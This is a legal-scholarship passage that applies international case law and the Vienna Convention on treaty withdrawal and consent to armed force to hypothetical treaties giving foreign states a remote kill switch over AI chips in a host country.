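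The Court gave little explanation even for informal consent. Kooijmans calls the earlier arrangement an "informal bilateral agreement", which recalls Roberto Ago's view that consent always produces an agreement between two states. Lieblich points out that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not affect the legal force of unwritten agreements. If Congo and Uganda had such an agreement, the Court allowed one party to end it alone and without notice, and did not explain why. It is simpler to suppose that the judges saw the arrangement as only a permission, which fits their words "authorization or consent".

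The order of events could therefore decide a dispute over chips. Suppose a ministry lets a foreign inspectorate operate a switch under an informal letter, and a year later the two states sign a treaty promising to "cooperate on chip security". The host state could argue that its consent still rests on the letter, so it can withdraw that consent without changing or ending the treaty. To defeat that argument, the switch holder would want the treaty to state that it replaces the letter and is the source of the permission.

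### A timetable for leaving is not permission to stay

Uganda claimed that it had Congo's consent again after July 1999 under the Lusaka Agreement, which Congo, Uganda and four other African states signed to stop the war. The agreement gave all foreign forces 180 days to leave, on a calendar that also included a national dialogue and the disarmament of armed groups. It provided that, until withdrawal began, "[a]ll forces shall remain in the declared and recorded locations". Uganda argued that Congo had consented to the presence of Ugandan troops for at least 180 days, and for longer if the earlier steps on the calendar did not take place.

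The International Court of Justice disagreed, noting that the agreement did not mention consent. The agreement took the "realities on the ground" as its starting point, including a large Ugandan army already spread across the country. The judges called it a *modus operandi*, an agreed way of working towards withdrawal, which did not declare the army's presence lawful. They also noted that in June 2000 the UN Security Council still described Uganda as violating Congo's sovereignty, while telling it to withdraw in line with the timetable. Two later plans, signed in 2000 at Kampala and Harare, postponed the withdrawal but did not change the troops' legal status.

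Parra-Aranguren (2005), in *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren*, objected that this put Uganda in an "impossible legal situation". He argued that its troops' presence was unlawful if they stayed until the agreed dates, but that Uganda broke the agreement if they left on other dates. He concluded that Congo had consented to their presence from 10 July 1999 until they left in June 2003, though not retroactively. Kateka agreed that the timetable amounted to consent and stressed that withdrawal was to follow the disarmament of the groups that had been attacking Congo's neighbours.

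The majority did not really answer this objection. It could have replied that Uganda created the dilemma by invading, and that an invader's agreement to leave in stages does not make its presence lawful in the meantime. It is still awkward to hold that a treaty can require a state to keep its troops where they have no right to be.

The Court found one exception. In the Luanda Agreement of 6 September 2002, Congo and Uganda agreed on a new schedule for withdrawal, most of it within 100 days. They also agreed that Ugandan troops "shall remain on the slopes of Mt. Ruwenzori", in the border area, until the two states had put security arrangements in place. The Court accepted that Congo had consented to those troops remaining.

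The Luanda Agreement's wording is close to that of the Lusaka Agreement, which also says that forces "shall remain" in certain places, so that phrase cannot explain why the Court treated the two agreements differently. The parties at Lusaka kept their armies wherever the fighting had left them, whereas the parties at Luanda chose one area and gave a reason for keeping troops there. The Court noted that they did so regardless of whether any troops were already there.

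### A treaty that regulates a switch without authorising it

Some chip agreements could resemble the one made at Lusaka. Suppose a government discovers that a foreign state can disable chips in its data centres through a mechanism it never agreed to. To settle the dispute, the foreign state promises to report any shutdown within a day and to remove the mechanism within 180 days. On the Court's reasoning, the host state has agreed to a way of ending the problem but has not consented to any shutdown in the meantime. If the foreign state disabled the chips on day 90 and reported it promptly, it would have kept its promise to report but would still need some other legal basis for the shutdown.

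A clause allowing shutdowns "only after 48 hours' notice" would be harder to classify, because it assumes that some shutdowns may go ahead. The history between the two states would probably matter. The Court found continuing permission in the vaguely worded border Protocol because Congo had not objected to the troops before the Protocol and accepted their operations after it. It refused to find permission in the much more detailed Lusaka Agreement, which the parties had signed during a war. A notice clause between states with a record of agreed shutdowns would therefore be better evidence of consent than the same clause in a settlement over a hidden backdoor.

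Neither result is much use to a switch holder that wants lasting rights. If a court treats the treaty as it treated the Lusaka Agreement, the switch holder has no consent. If the court treats the treaty like the border Protocol, the consent comes from the earlier practice, and the host state can withdraw that consent at any time.

Parra-Aranguren's dilemma could also arise under a licence design. A treaty might require the switch holder to keep its licensing server running during a phase-out without saying whether it could refuse a licence. The switch holder would then have to operate the system but might have no right to use it to stop a chip.

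A foreign party that controls infrastructure is safer with a clause like the one on Mount Ruwenzori, which specifies what may stay, where and until when. The Court did not have to decide whether Congo could have revoked that consent before the security arrangements were in place.

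## Testing whether the treaty lets the host state out

Consent that comes from a treaty is much harder to revoke than Congo's informal permission was, because the law of treaties presumes that a treaty continues. Sir Humphrey Waldock was the British jurist who prepared the drafts that became the Vienna Convention. His *Second report on the law of treaties* (Waldock, 1963) put the burden on the party that denies a properly concluded treaty still binds it, because governments had so often invented grounds for escaping inconvenient promises. Under Article 42 of the Convention, a party may leave only under the treaty's own terms or on a ground that the Convention recognises.

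The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) has 119 parties. The United States is not one of them, but many of the rules on leaving treaties also bind it as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. A companion convention of 1986 contains nearly the same rules for treaties with international organisations, so it makes little difference here whether the switch holder is a state or an inspectorate.

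### Exits the parties agreed on

The adviser should begin with the treaty's final clauses. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Most modern treaties have a clause on duration or exit. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) found that fixed terms usually ran from one to twelve years, though a few ran to 99. Many treaties ran for a short first period and then continued until a party gave six or twelve months' notice. If a kill switch treaty has a clause like this, the host state can lawfully revoke its consent by following the clause exactly, but it must tolerate the switch until the notice expires.

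Without such a clause, the host state can ask the other parties to release it. They can agree in any form, because the Commission rejected the theory that states can end a treaty only by an equally formal instrument. Their conduct can be enough. If nobody has maintained or used a switch for fifteen years and no party has complained, a tribunal might infer that all the parties agreed to abandon it. But any party can block this route by refusing, and a switch holder that still values the switch will refuse.

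### When the treaty has no exit clause

Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. A party cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In both cases the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

The diplomatic conference that adopted the Convention added the exception for the treaty's nature. The International Law Commission's draft had contained only the exception for intention. In 1966 some members of the Commission wanted to imply a right to leave certain kinds of treaty, such as alliances, but the majority thought a treaty's nature was only one piece of evidence about what the parties had intended. Everyone accepted that some treaties, such as peace treaties and those fixing a boundary, exclude a right to leave by their nature.

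A treaty's silence on withdrawal is hard to interpret even when the drafters discussed it. At the 1958 conference on the law of the sea, delegates voted 32 to 12, with 23 abstentions, against including an exit clause in the conventions that codified existing law. Some thought such a clause was inconsistent with codification, while others thought states already had a right to leave under customary law. The vote therefore does not show whether the delegates who rejected the clause believed that states could leave.

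### The dams on the Danube

The nearest precedent on shared infrastructure is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest to generate electricity, improve navigation and control floods. Czechoslovakia would run a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo, on its own territory. Hungary would run a smaller one downstream at Nagymaros and control the sluices at Dunakiliti, upstream of Gabčíkovo. The treaty described the project as "a single and indivisible operational system of works".

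The project met intense criticism in Hungary, whose government came to see it as a grave risk to the environment and to Budapest's water. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia, which had by then invested heavily, planned a substitute called Variant C that would divert the river on its own territory without Hungarian help. Construction began in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty on 25 May. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water into the canal for Gabčíkovo.

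The Court held by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had no right to abandon its part of the works, and by ten to five that Czechoslovakia had no right to put Variant C into operation. It also held, by eleven to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

The treaty had no exit clause, and the judges saw no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal. They described the treaty as "a long-standing and durable régime of joint investment and joint operation" and concluded that Hungary could end it only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention. Their reasoning takes up one short paragraph and does not discuss Article 56's two exceptions separately, so the judgment is better evidence of the result in such a case than of how to reach it.

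The International Court of Justice also addressed the withdrawal of consent. Czechoslovakia had argued that Hungary had already accepted essentially what Variant C involved. The Court replied that Hungary had agreed to divert the river only as part of a joint operation with shared benefits. Hungary's "suspension and withdrawal of that consent" violated its obligations, but its earlier consent to the joint scheme did not authorise Czechoslovakia to divert the river alone.

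A host state that revokes treaty consent without a valid ground would be in Hungary's position, and the treaty would remain in force. The switch holder might be better placed than Czechoslovakia. If the treaty gave the switch holder sole power to stop the chips, stopping them over the host state's protest would still be what that state had agreed to. If the treaty required both governments to approve each shutdown, the host state would breach the treaty by refusing, but the switch holder could not lawfully proceed alone.

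The ruling required the two states to negotiate, set up joint operation of the Gabčíkovo works and compensate each other, unless they agreed otherwise. The original project was still not completed, because Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros.

### Whether a kill switch treaty implies a right to leave

If a kill switch treaty has no exit clause, the host state's best argument for leaving is that the treaty resembles arms control, and states hardly ever accept limits on their weapons without keeping a right to withdraw. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and most later agreements contain a similar clause. On this view, it would be strange to read the lack of an exit clause as a permanent surrender of control over a country's computing, when governments have refused to surrender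 control over their missiles permanently.

The host state could also compare the arrangement to an alliance or to a headquarters agreement, which lets an international organisation keep its headquarters in a country. Several members of the International Law Commission thought that headquarters agreements were by nature open to denunciation. An inspectorate with a licensing office in the host state would be rather like such an organisation.

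The switch holder can cite the same arms control practice against the host state. If negotiators almost always include an exit clause, they presumably left one out of this treaty on purpose. The omission would look especially deliberate if the treaty followed the 2025 model agreement on superintelligence but dropped its withdrawal article.

In 1997, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, concluded in its General Comment 26 that no party could leave. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because the Covenant's own Optional Protocol allows denunciation, as does the convention on racial discrimination, which states had adopted a year before the Covenant. The Committee added that the rights in the Covenant belong to the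 people living in a state's territory, and that a government cannot take them away by renouncing the treaty. General comments are not binding, but the UN Secretary-General had also told North Korea that it could not leave without every party's agreement, and North Korea later resumed reporting to the Committee.

Only the Committee's first reason applies well to chips. A kill switch treaty might protect the public from dangerous AI, but it is mainly an exchange of promises between governments and gives individuals no rights against their own state.

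The switch holder has a stronger argument from reliance. It may have shipped its best chips, or shut down some of its own data centres, because it expected the switch to last. It could argue that this created a durable regime like the one on the Danube. The host state would reply that the Danube treaty created a jointly owned system on a shared river, whereas the data centres belong to the host state's own companies and stand on its own land.

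The switch holder seems to have the stronger case, mainly because Article 56 makes staying the default and the host state has to prove an exception. The question is closer than in the Danube case, and evidence from the negotiations could easily change the result. If the host state's foreign minister told parliament before ratification that the country could always leave, and the other side knew this and did not object, the host state would have a good argument that both had intended to allow withdrawal.

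Even if the host state succeeded, it would have to wait twelve months. A large training run takes months, so the switch holder could probably still stop any run under way when the notice arrived.

### Breach by the switch holder

A host state that cannot show a right to leave the treaty needs another ground under the Convention, most likely a material breach through misuse of the switch. Under Article 60, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, or violates "a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

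Shutting down agreed chips to win a trade dispute would almost certainly be a material breach, while filing a report a week late would not. The International Law Commission chose the word "material" over "fundamental" since a party might have joined only because of a secondary provision that made the treaty work. A switch holder that refused to let auditors check who controls the signing key might therefore commit a material breach, even if it had never stopped a chip.

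A treaty with many parties gives the host state less freedom. If one switch holder's breach specially affects the host state, the host state may suspend the treaty in its relations with that party, but terminating the treaty takes a unanimous decision of the other parties. Any other party may also suspend the treaty for itself if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes every other party's position. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, because if one state rearms, its neighbours cannot protect themselves without also breaking their promises to states that have done nothing wrong. A multilateral kill switch treaty would probably qualify, so if one government stripped the mechanism from its chips and began a forbidden training run, every other host state could suspend its own consent.

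Hungary's claim of material breach failed mostly because of its timing. Hungary relied on Variant C, but the International Court of Justice held that building the works was lawful and that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992. Hungary's notice of termination in May was therefore premature. The Court added that Hungary's own earlier breaches had led to the diversion and prejudiced its right to terminate, so even a well-timed notice would have failed.

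This rule is awkward for a host state because a switch holder may be able to misuse a switch within seconds of preparing to do so. Suppose engineers find that the switch holder has written software to disable chips outside the treaty. Under the Court's reasoning, this might count only as preparation, and the host state would have to wait for an unlawful shutdown unless the treaty also prohibited developing the software.

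The Court narrowed this ground in two other ways. First, a state can terminate a treaty only for a breach of that treaty, so a switch holder's violation of a trade agreement would not release the host state from a chip agreement, although it might justify other measures. Second, breaches on both sides do not end a treaty, so a kill switch treaty would remain in force even if both governments cheated on it. The judges feared "disturbing implications" if a state could cite mutual non-compliance to set aside a treaty that the parties had carried out for years at great cost.

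The host state's revocation could be a material breach too, since it might amount to repudiating the treaty. That would entitle the foreign state in control to terminate the treaty, which it rarely wants to do. Czechoslovakia had the same option in 1989 but did not use it, because ending the treaty would not have got the dams built.

### Impossibility and emergencies

Article 61 allows a party to end a treaty when something indispensable for performing it has permanently disappeared. The International Law Commission's examples were an island that sinks, a river that dries up and a dam or hydroelectric plant that is destroyed. If the obstacle is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. The conference that drafted the Convention declined to extend the rule to a state that could not make payments because of serious financial difficulties.

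Hungary argued that the treaty's essential object was a joint investment compatible with the environment, and that this had disappeared. The Court did not decide whether a legal arrangement could count as an "object", but found that the arrangement still existed because three articles of the treaty let the parties adjust the project to environmental needs by negotiation. And if joint operation had become impossible, that was originally because Hungary had not done its share of the building. Article 61 does not allow a party to invoke an impossibility caused by its own breach.

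A fire that destroyed one data centre would not meet this test if the treaty also covered the host state's other chips. The permanent loss of the only key that could sign licences might meet it, unless the parties could install a new one. A government could not plead that the mechanism no longer worked if its own engineers had disabled it.

Hungary also pleaded necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The Court rejected the plea on the facts, because Hungary had not shown that the dangers were certain enough or imminent in 1989. It also held that necessity cannot terminate a treaty. The treaty may be "dormant" during the emergency, but the duty to comply revives when it ends. A host state might therefore be excused for blocking a shutdown that was about to disable its hospitals,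 but its consent to the switch would apply again once patients were safe.

### Whether a leap in AI capability would be enough

AI may change so much after signature that the host state no longer sees the treaty as the one it agreed to. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but the conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

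Hungary relied on the collapse of communism, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court accepted that political conditions had mattered in 1977, but held that they were not closely enough linked to a treaty on energy, floods and navigation. It found that the project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. It also found that the environmental developments were not "completely unforeseen", and that the treaty already had articles that let the parties take account of them. The Court rejected Hungary's separate argument that new environmental law prevented it from performing the treaty for much the same reasons.

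By that standard, an argument that AI has become more powerful should fail. The parties would have agreed to the switch because they expected AI to become more powerful, and the switch is meant for dangerous new systems. If progress had instead made it possible to build dangerous systems on a few chips outside the treaty, the switch might become nearly useless. But the host state's obligation would be no heavier, and a treaty that turns out to be a poor bargain is still binding.

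A better argument would rest on the host state's dependence on the chips. Suppose the covered chips were used for research when the treaty came into force, and ten years later they run the country's hospitals, banks and power grid. The host state must still tolerate a shutdown, but a shutdown would now stop much of the economy. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the Court asked whether a change had made performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". A host state in this position could plausibly argue that its dependence on the chips had done so.

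The host state would still have to show that the parties had not foreseen the change. The switch holder would cite speeches from the time of signature predicting that AI would transform the economy. The host state could reply that the parties expected better models but not this degree of dependence on particular chips, and the Court has never decided how specific foresight has to be. A preamble stating that the switch covers only experimental systems would greatly help the host state, because it would also show that this limit was an essential basis of consent. A clause for revising the list of covered chips would weaken the host state's case, as the adjustment articles weakened Hungary's.

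In *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, Iceland argued that changes in fishing techniques had released it from a 1961 agreement to let the Court decide disputes over its fishing limits. The Court disagreed, holding that the duty to go to court was the same as before, regardless of how fishing had changed. Similarly, a leap in AI could transform some duties in a kill switch treaty and leave others, such as reporting or arbitration, unchanged.

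A new government's dislike of the treaty is not normally a fundamental change. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to say that a change of policy could never count, while others thought a complete realignment might justify ending an alliance. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, so a host state that achieved the leap through a forbidden training run could not use the leap as grounds for leaving.

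States have seldom succeeded with this ground. The Commission found that national courts had often recognised the principle but had always declined to apply it. In a rare exception, the European Court of Justice in 1998 upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war had broken out there. The Commission expected the rule to be useful mainly for persuading an unyielding partner to renegotiate. A host state that has come to depend on its chips can more realistically aim for a narrower switch with exemptions for essential services than for a complete exit.

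### Notice, objections and delay

A host state with a good ground for leaving a treaty must still follow the procedure in Article 65 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may carry out its proposal by sending them a formal instrument. It can change its mind at any time before the instrument takes effect.

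A state cannot end consent given in a treaty merely by making an accusation at a summit, as Congo did to end its informal consent. The International Law Commission observed that governments sometimes denounce treaties in public speeches at moments of tension, but it insisted that a speech could not replace the formal act.

If another party objects, the two sides must seek a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or another peaceful means. If they find no solution within twelve months, either side can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, but the conciliators' report does not bind them. Either side may instead take a dispute about peremptory norms to the International Court of Justice. The Commission admitted that it had no answer to a final deadlock, in which each government would have to judge the situation and act "as good faith demands". A host state that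 stops performing in the meantime risks a tribunal later finding its ground inadequate, as happened to Hungary.

Hungary gave six days' notice of termination, far short of the Vienna Convention's three months. The Convention did not apply directly, because both states had ratified it only after signing their treaty, but they agreed that its procedural articles generally reflected customary law. The Court treated the short notice as further support for its view that the termination was premature.

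An international body that controls infrastructure in a host state may be entitled to consultation as well as notice. After Egypt's peace talks with Israel, a regional committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended moving its office from Alexandria to Amman. A 1951 agreement between Egypt and the WHO let either side leave on two years' notice if a year of talks about revising it had failed, but states disagreed about whether this covered moving the office. The International Court of Justice did not settle that dispute in its advisory opinion, *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980). It relied instead on the general duty of a host state and an international organisation to cooperate in good faith.

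Egypt and the organisation therefore had to consult each other about the conditions for a move and negotiate an orderly transfer. Whichever wanted the move also had to give reasonable notice. The International Court of Justice (1980) set no fixed period, but mentioned the twelve months in Article 56 as one indication of what might be reasonable. The organisation was considering leaving, but the same duties would have applied to Egypt if it had wanted the office gone. A host state ending an inspectorate's control over its chips would probably have to discuss who would unlock them, in what order, and how to keep essential services running.

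The Court required reasonable notice again in *Nicaragua* (1984). In 1946 the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction and promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that it was excluding disputes with Central American states, effective immediately, and Nicaragua sued it three days later. The United States argued that Nicaragua could withdraw its own acceptance at once, because it had no notice period, and that the United States could therefore do the same. The Court held the United States to its six months. It also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn at once, because good faith required treating its acceptance like a treaty with no clause on duration, which a state can leave only after reasonable notice, and three days was plainly too short.

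These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Congo v. Uganda*, in which the Court required no notice. The most likely explanation is that Congo had given only informal permission, and to foreign soldiers, whereas Egypt and the United States had each made a formal commitment. A host state that consented to an inspectorate in a public declaration would be closer to the United States' position than to Congo's.

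### Revoking consent to the switch alone

A host state may want to remove the switch but keep the treaty's other benefits, such as its supply of advanced chips and its rivals' promises to limit their own training runs. Article 44 usually prevents this, because a party can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. The International Law Commission presumed that parties who wanted to allow partial withdrawal would have provided for it.

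A state may invoke one of the Convention's other grounds against particular clauses alone if the ground relates solely to those clauses and three conditions are met. The clauses must be separable from the rest of the treaty in their application, accepting them must not have been an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole, and it must not be unjust to continue performing the rest.

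In a treaty designed around a kill switch, the host state would fail the second condition, because the other parties would not have sold it the chips or limited their own data centres without the switch. The host state would have a better chance if the switch were a minor annex to a broad agreement on research and trade. Similarly, a German court once held that a change of circumstances could not release a state from the restrictive clauses alone in an exchange of territory, because those clauses had been an essential part of the deal.

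Material breach is the main exception, since Article 60 allows a party to suspend a treaty "in whole or in part". If the switch holder misuses the switch, the host state may be able to suspend its consent to further shutdowns while the rest of the treaty continues. In every other case, before sending a notice, the host state should work out what it would lose if the whole agreement ended.

### What survives the end of the treaty

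Under Article 70, termination releases the parties from further performing the treaty, but it does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. A shutdown that was lawful before termination therefore remains lawful, and if the switch holder already owed compensation for a mistaken shutdown, it still owes it. The same rule applies when one state leaves a multilateral treaty, from the date its withdrawal takes effect.

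Terminating the treaty seems to end the switch holder's right to stop chips delivered under it. Article 70 releases the host state from further performance, which would include tolerating a shutdown next year. A switch holder might argue that installing the mechanism created a "legal situation" that also survives termination, but by that reasoning most long-term treaties would still bind their parties after they ended.

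But termination also releases the switch holder. If the chips need signed licences to run, the switch holder's treaty duty to keep signing those licences ends on the same day as the host state's duty to tolerate the switch. Article 43 preserves duties that exist independently of the treaty, but no general rule of international law obliges one state to keep another's chips running. Article 70 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so a host state that wants working chips after it leaves needs a survival clause requiring the switch holder to unlock them.

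## When consent to armed force can be revoked despite a treaty

Under the ordinary law of treaties, a host state is bound by its consent unless the treaty provides an exit or one of a few narrow grounds applies. But many international lawyers think a state can revoke its consent to armed force at any time, whatever it promised. If they are right, and if a remote shutdown of chips counts as armed force, a host state could revoke its consent to a kill switch without proving breach, impossibility or changed circumstances.

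The legal debate is about intervention by invitation, in which one state uses armed force in another with the consent of that state's government, usually against rebels or rioters. Nolte (2011), in *Intervention by Invitation*, found examples in every region of the world. He observed that, even during the Cold War, states that objected usually denied that the government had invited foreign troops, and almost never denied that it was allowed to. For example, the Soviet Union claimed it had been invited into Afghanistan in 1979, but its forces killed the Afghan president two days after they invaded.

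Revocation is a difficult question when a state agreed by treaty, perhaps decades ago, that foreign troops could come in certain circumstances, and now tells them to stay away. It poses no such difficulty when a government asks for help and gets it soon afterwards.

### The Rhodes resolution

A state that has requested military assistance is free to withdraw its consent "at any time, irrespective of the expression of consent through a treaty", under Article 5 of *Military assistance on request* (2011). This resolution, which the Institute of International Law adopted at Rhodes, is the strongest authority for allowing a state to revoke its consent.

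Article 4(3) gives the host state even more protection than Article 5, under which it has to object. If the assistance is based on a treaty, the assisting state also needs an ad hoc request from the host state for the specific case. Applied to a kill switch, this rule would mean that standing consent never authorised a shutdown by itself, and a host state could prevent one by staying silent. That would make the switch nearly useless, because its purpose is to work when the host government does not want it to.

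The Institute is a learned society and cannot make law, but a court might follow its resolution if the judges found the reasoning good or thought the resolution reflected what states do. The resolution covers only sending armed forces to help a government against private groups or individuals, during riots, terrorism and other unrest below the level of a civil war. The Institute had dealt with civil wars in a 1975 resolution, in which it told states not to assist either side. Only 16 members voted for the 1975 resolution, with 6 against and 16 abstaining.

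The resolution's exclusion of civil wars probably matters little for revocation, since it would be odd if a government could send foreign troops home during a riot but had to keep them once the riot became a war. The purpose of the assistance is a more serious obstacle for a host state that wants to rely on the resolution. Soldiers who put down a riot are helping the government that invited them, so that government has an obvious claim to decide when that help should end. This reasoning may not extend to a kill switch, which restrains the host government or companies under its protection.

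*Intervention by Invitation* (Hafner 2009), the report from which the resolution developed, set aside the American treaty right to defend the Panama Canal because its aim was not to help Panama's government. The report suggested that the United States would not need a fresh request to use that right. A switch holder could likewise argue that stopping a dangerous training run is not meant to help the host government and needs no fresh request.

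### Why a present objection might override an old promise

Hafner, an Austrian lawyer and the Institute's rapporteur, argued mainly from territorial sovereignty. Foreign military action on a state's territory interferes with a core element of its identity as a state, so the state must be able to revoke its consent. If a treaty gives only a general right to intervene, the foreign state needs ad hoc consent before it acts. If the treaty clearly specifies the circumstances and the measures, a fresh request may be unnecessary, but the host state can still revoke its consent. The Institute went further than Hafner, since Article 4(3) does not exempt precise treaties from the need for ad hoc consent.

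The American scholar David Wippman reached a similar conclusion. Lieblich reports that Wippman argued that what the state wants when the troops arrive should prevail over what it wanted when it signed the treaty. Because these treaties concern the core of a state's independence and also affect other countries' interest in peace, Wippman would read an implied right to revoke consent into all of them.

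Sovereignty alone does not seem to support this conclusion. States often give up important powers by treaty, and a state can even agree to merge with another and cease to exist. If it can do that, it is not obvious why it cannot agree to admit foreign troops after a coup, so the argument needs a reason to treat force differently from other powers.

Hafner's fallback argument is that even if the host state has no legal right to object, foreign troops who act against its present will are still using force against it. The other state may be entitled to take countermeasures if the objection breaches the treaty, but those countermeasures cannot include force. The host state is then like a homeowner who dismisses a builder halfway through a job, which breaks the contract but still means the builder has to leave.

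The fallback argument is more modest than Article 5, which describes the state as "free" to withdraw its consent and so suggests that withdrawal breaches no obligation. Under the fallback argument, revocation takes effect but may still be a breach. This might hurt the host state, because the switch holder could lawfully respond by withholding something it had promised, such as new chips.

Neither position had the support of every member of the Institute's committee. Hafner recorded general support for withdrawal at any time, but Budislav Vukas of Croatia referred to a new situation arising that would make withdrawal possible. Michael Reisman and Mahnoush Arsanjani thought the answer depended on the terms of the treaty.

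### Troops who overstay

The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression also covers troops stationed abroad by agreement. Under Article 3(e), their state commits an act of aggression if it uses them in breach of the agreement's conditions, or keeps them in the host country "beyond the termination of the agreement". In 2014, for example, Russian troops left their leased bases in Crimea and helped seize the peninsula from Ukraine, breaking the conditions of the lease long before it was due to expire.

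Lieblich concludes from Article 3(e) that an intervention becomes aggression once the host state withdraws its consent. Hafner infers more tentatively that if the drafters had in mind a state's right to end such a treaty unilaterally, a state must also be able to withdraw consent it gave unilaterally.

But the text does not establish that any such right exists. Suppose a base agreement runs until 2040 and the host government announces in 2030 that it is over. Whether the troops have stayed beyond "the termination of the agreement" depends on whether the announcement terminated it, which is the question in dispute. Article 3(e) shows how serious the consequences are if revocation works, but not when it works. It also covers only armed forces within the host state's territory, so it would not apply to someone who used a server abroad to stop chips from working.

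### The case for holding a state to its word

Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, argue against letting a state freely revoke consent it gave by treaty. They start from the rule that a treaty binds a state through every change of government, so nobody has to renew its consent. A state that regrets its promise must keep it until it has withdrawn by the treaty's own procedure. They also argue that if force is important enough to be exempt from this rule, it is unclear where the exemptions would end, since governments make promises about many important things. Treaties are often careful compromises, and a state that could cancel one clause at will would upset the whole bargain.

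Their best argument is a practical one about treaties that allow other states to intervene after a coup or during mass atrocities. The government then in power will nearly always refuse, because it carried out the coup or is committing the atrocities. If intervention requires its consent, the clause fails in the cases it was written for. A kill switch treaty has the same problem, because a government that has secretly begun a forbidden training run will not agree to have it stopped.

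This argument shows that free revocation is inconvenient, not that the law forbids it. A revocable clause would still have some value, because it could commit the other members to help a lawful government that asked, and a state that revoked its consent in breach of the treaty could face sanctions. But the drafters wanted much more than this, and sanctions would not stop a training run.

In *Congo v. Uganda*, the International Court of Justice let Congo withdraw its informal consent to Uganda's intervention whenever it chose. Buchan and Tsagourias also rely on the case, but their reading that the Court rejected a state's right to withdraw consent at will is hard to accept. They infer that a state must follow a treaty's rules to withdraw consent given by treaty, which goes beyond what the judges decided.

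Harrell concluded that an earlier treaty can override a government's present wishes, within the limits of peremptory norms. Hafner pointed out that Harrell was writing about regional organisations, whose collective decisions provide some check against abuse. Harrell's argument is therefore more useful to a treaty body that votes on shutdowns than to a single rival government that can order one alone.

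Unlike Harrell, Lieblich concludes that the host state can always withdraw its consent, although he treats every consensual intervention as an international agreement, even if the parties made it orally. He relies on the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who argued that a state may withdraw its consent even in breach of a treaty, as long as it still has a government capable of doing so. After that, Dinstein argued, foreign military action violates the UN Charter's ban on force, and no treaty can authorise the violation because the ban is a peremptory norm. This argument fails if the ban is not peremptory, or if a treaty can take an intervention outside it.

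### Whether consent is a defence or part of the ban

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Lawyers agree that a government's invitation can make foreign military action lawful, but they disagree about how it does so.

On one view, consent is a defence. Military action on another state's territory infringes the ban on the use of force, but the host state's consent justifies it under Article 20 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, much as a patient's consent justifies a surgeon's cut. On the other view, the absence of consent is part of the ban itself, so military action with the host state's consent does not infringe it. Theft is defined in a similar way, as taking someone's property without permission, so a person who accepts a gift needs no defence to a charge of theft.

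The defence view conflicts with Article 26 of the same articles, under which no circumstance precluding wrongfulness can justify the breach of a peremptory norm. If the ban on force is peremptory and consent is only a defence to breaching it, consent can never make foreign military action lawful. States do not accept this conclusion. In its commentary on Article 26, the International Law Commission acknowledges the problem, noting that a state's consent may be relevant to some peremptory norms and that a state may validly consent to a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

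Most writers have therefore come to the view that the ban covers only force used without consent. Hafner preferred to seek the answer in the rules on force and intervention themselves, and according to Nolte, so did most members of the Commission. The British government took the same position in 2014 when it explained its air strikes in Iraq, saying that the ban does not apply if the state where the force is used requests it or consents to it.

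Buchan and Tsagourias also think that lack of consent is part of the ban on force in Article 2(4). This view seems to favour the host state, because the ban would apply once that state revoked its consent, but they reach the opposite result. In their opinion, consent in a treaty takes military action outside Article 2(4) just as well as an invitation given the same day.

A state's consent to armed force in a treaty could work like consent to surgery or like a gift. A patient who signed a form last month can still tell the surgeon to stop, because the law requires consent at the time of the operation. Someone who gave away a bicycle last year cannot call the new owner a thief today, because the gift was complete when it was made. Deciding whether consent is a defence or part of the ban on force does not settle which kind of consent a treaty contains. A court would still have to decide whether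 the state's will when it signed the treaty or its will now should count.

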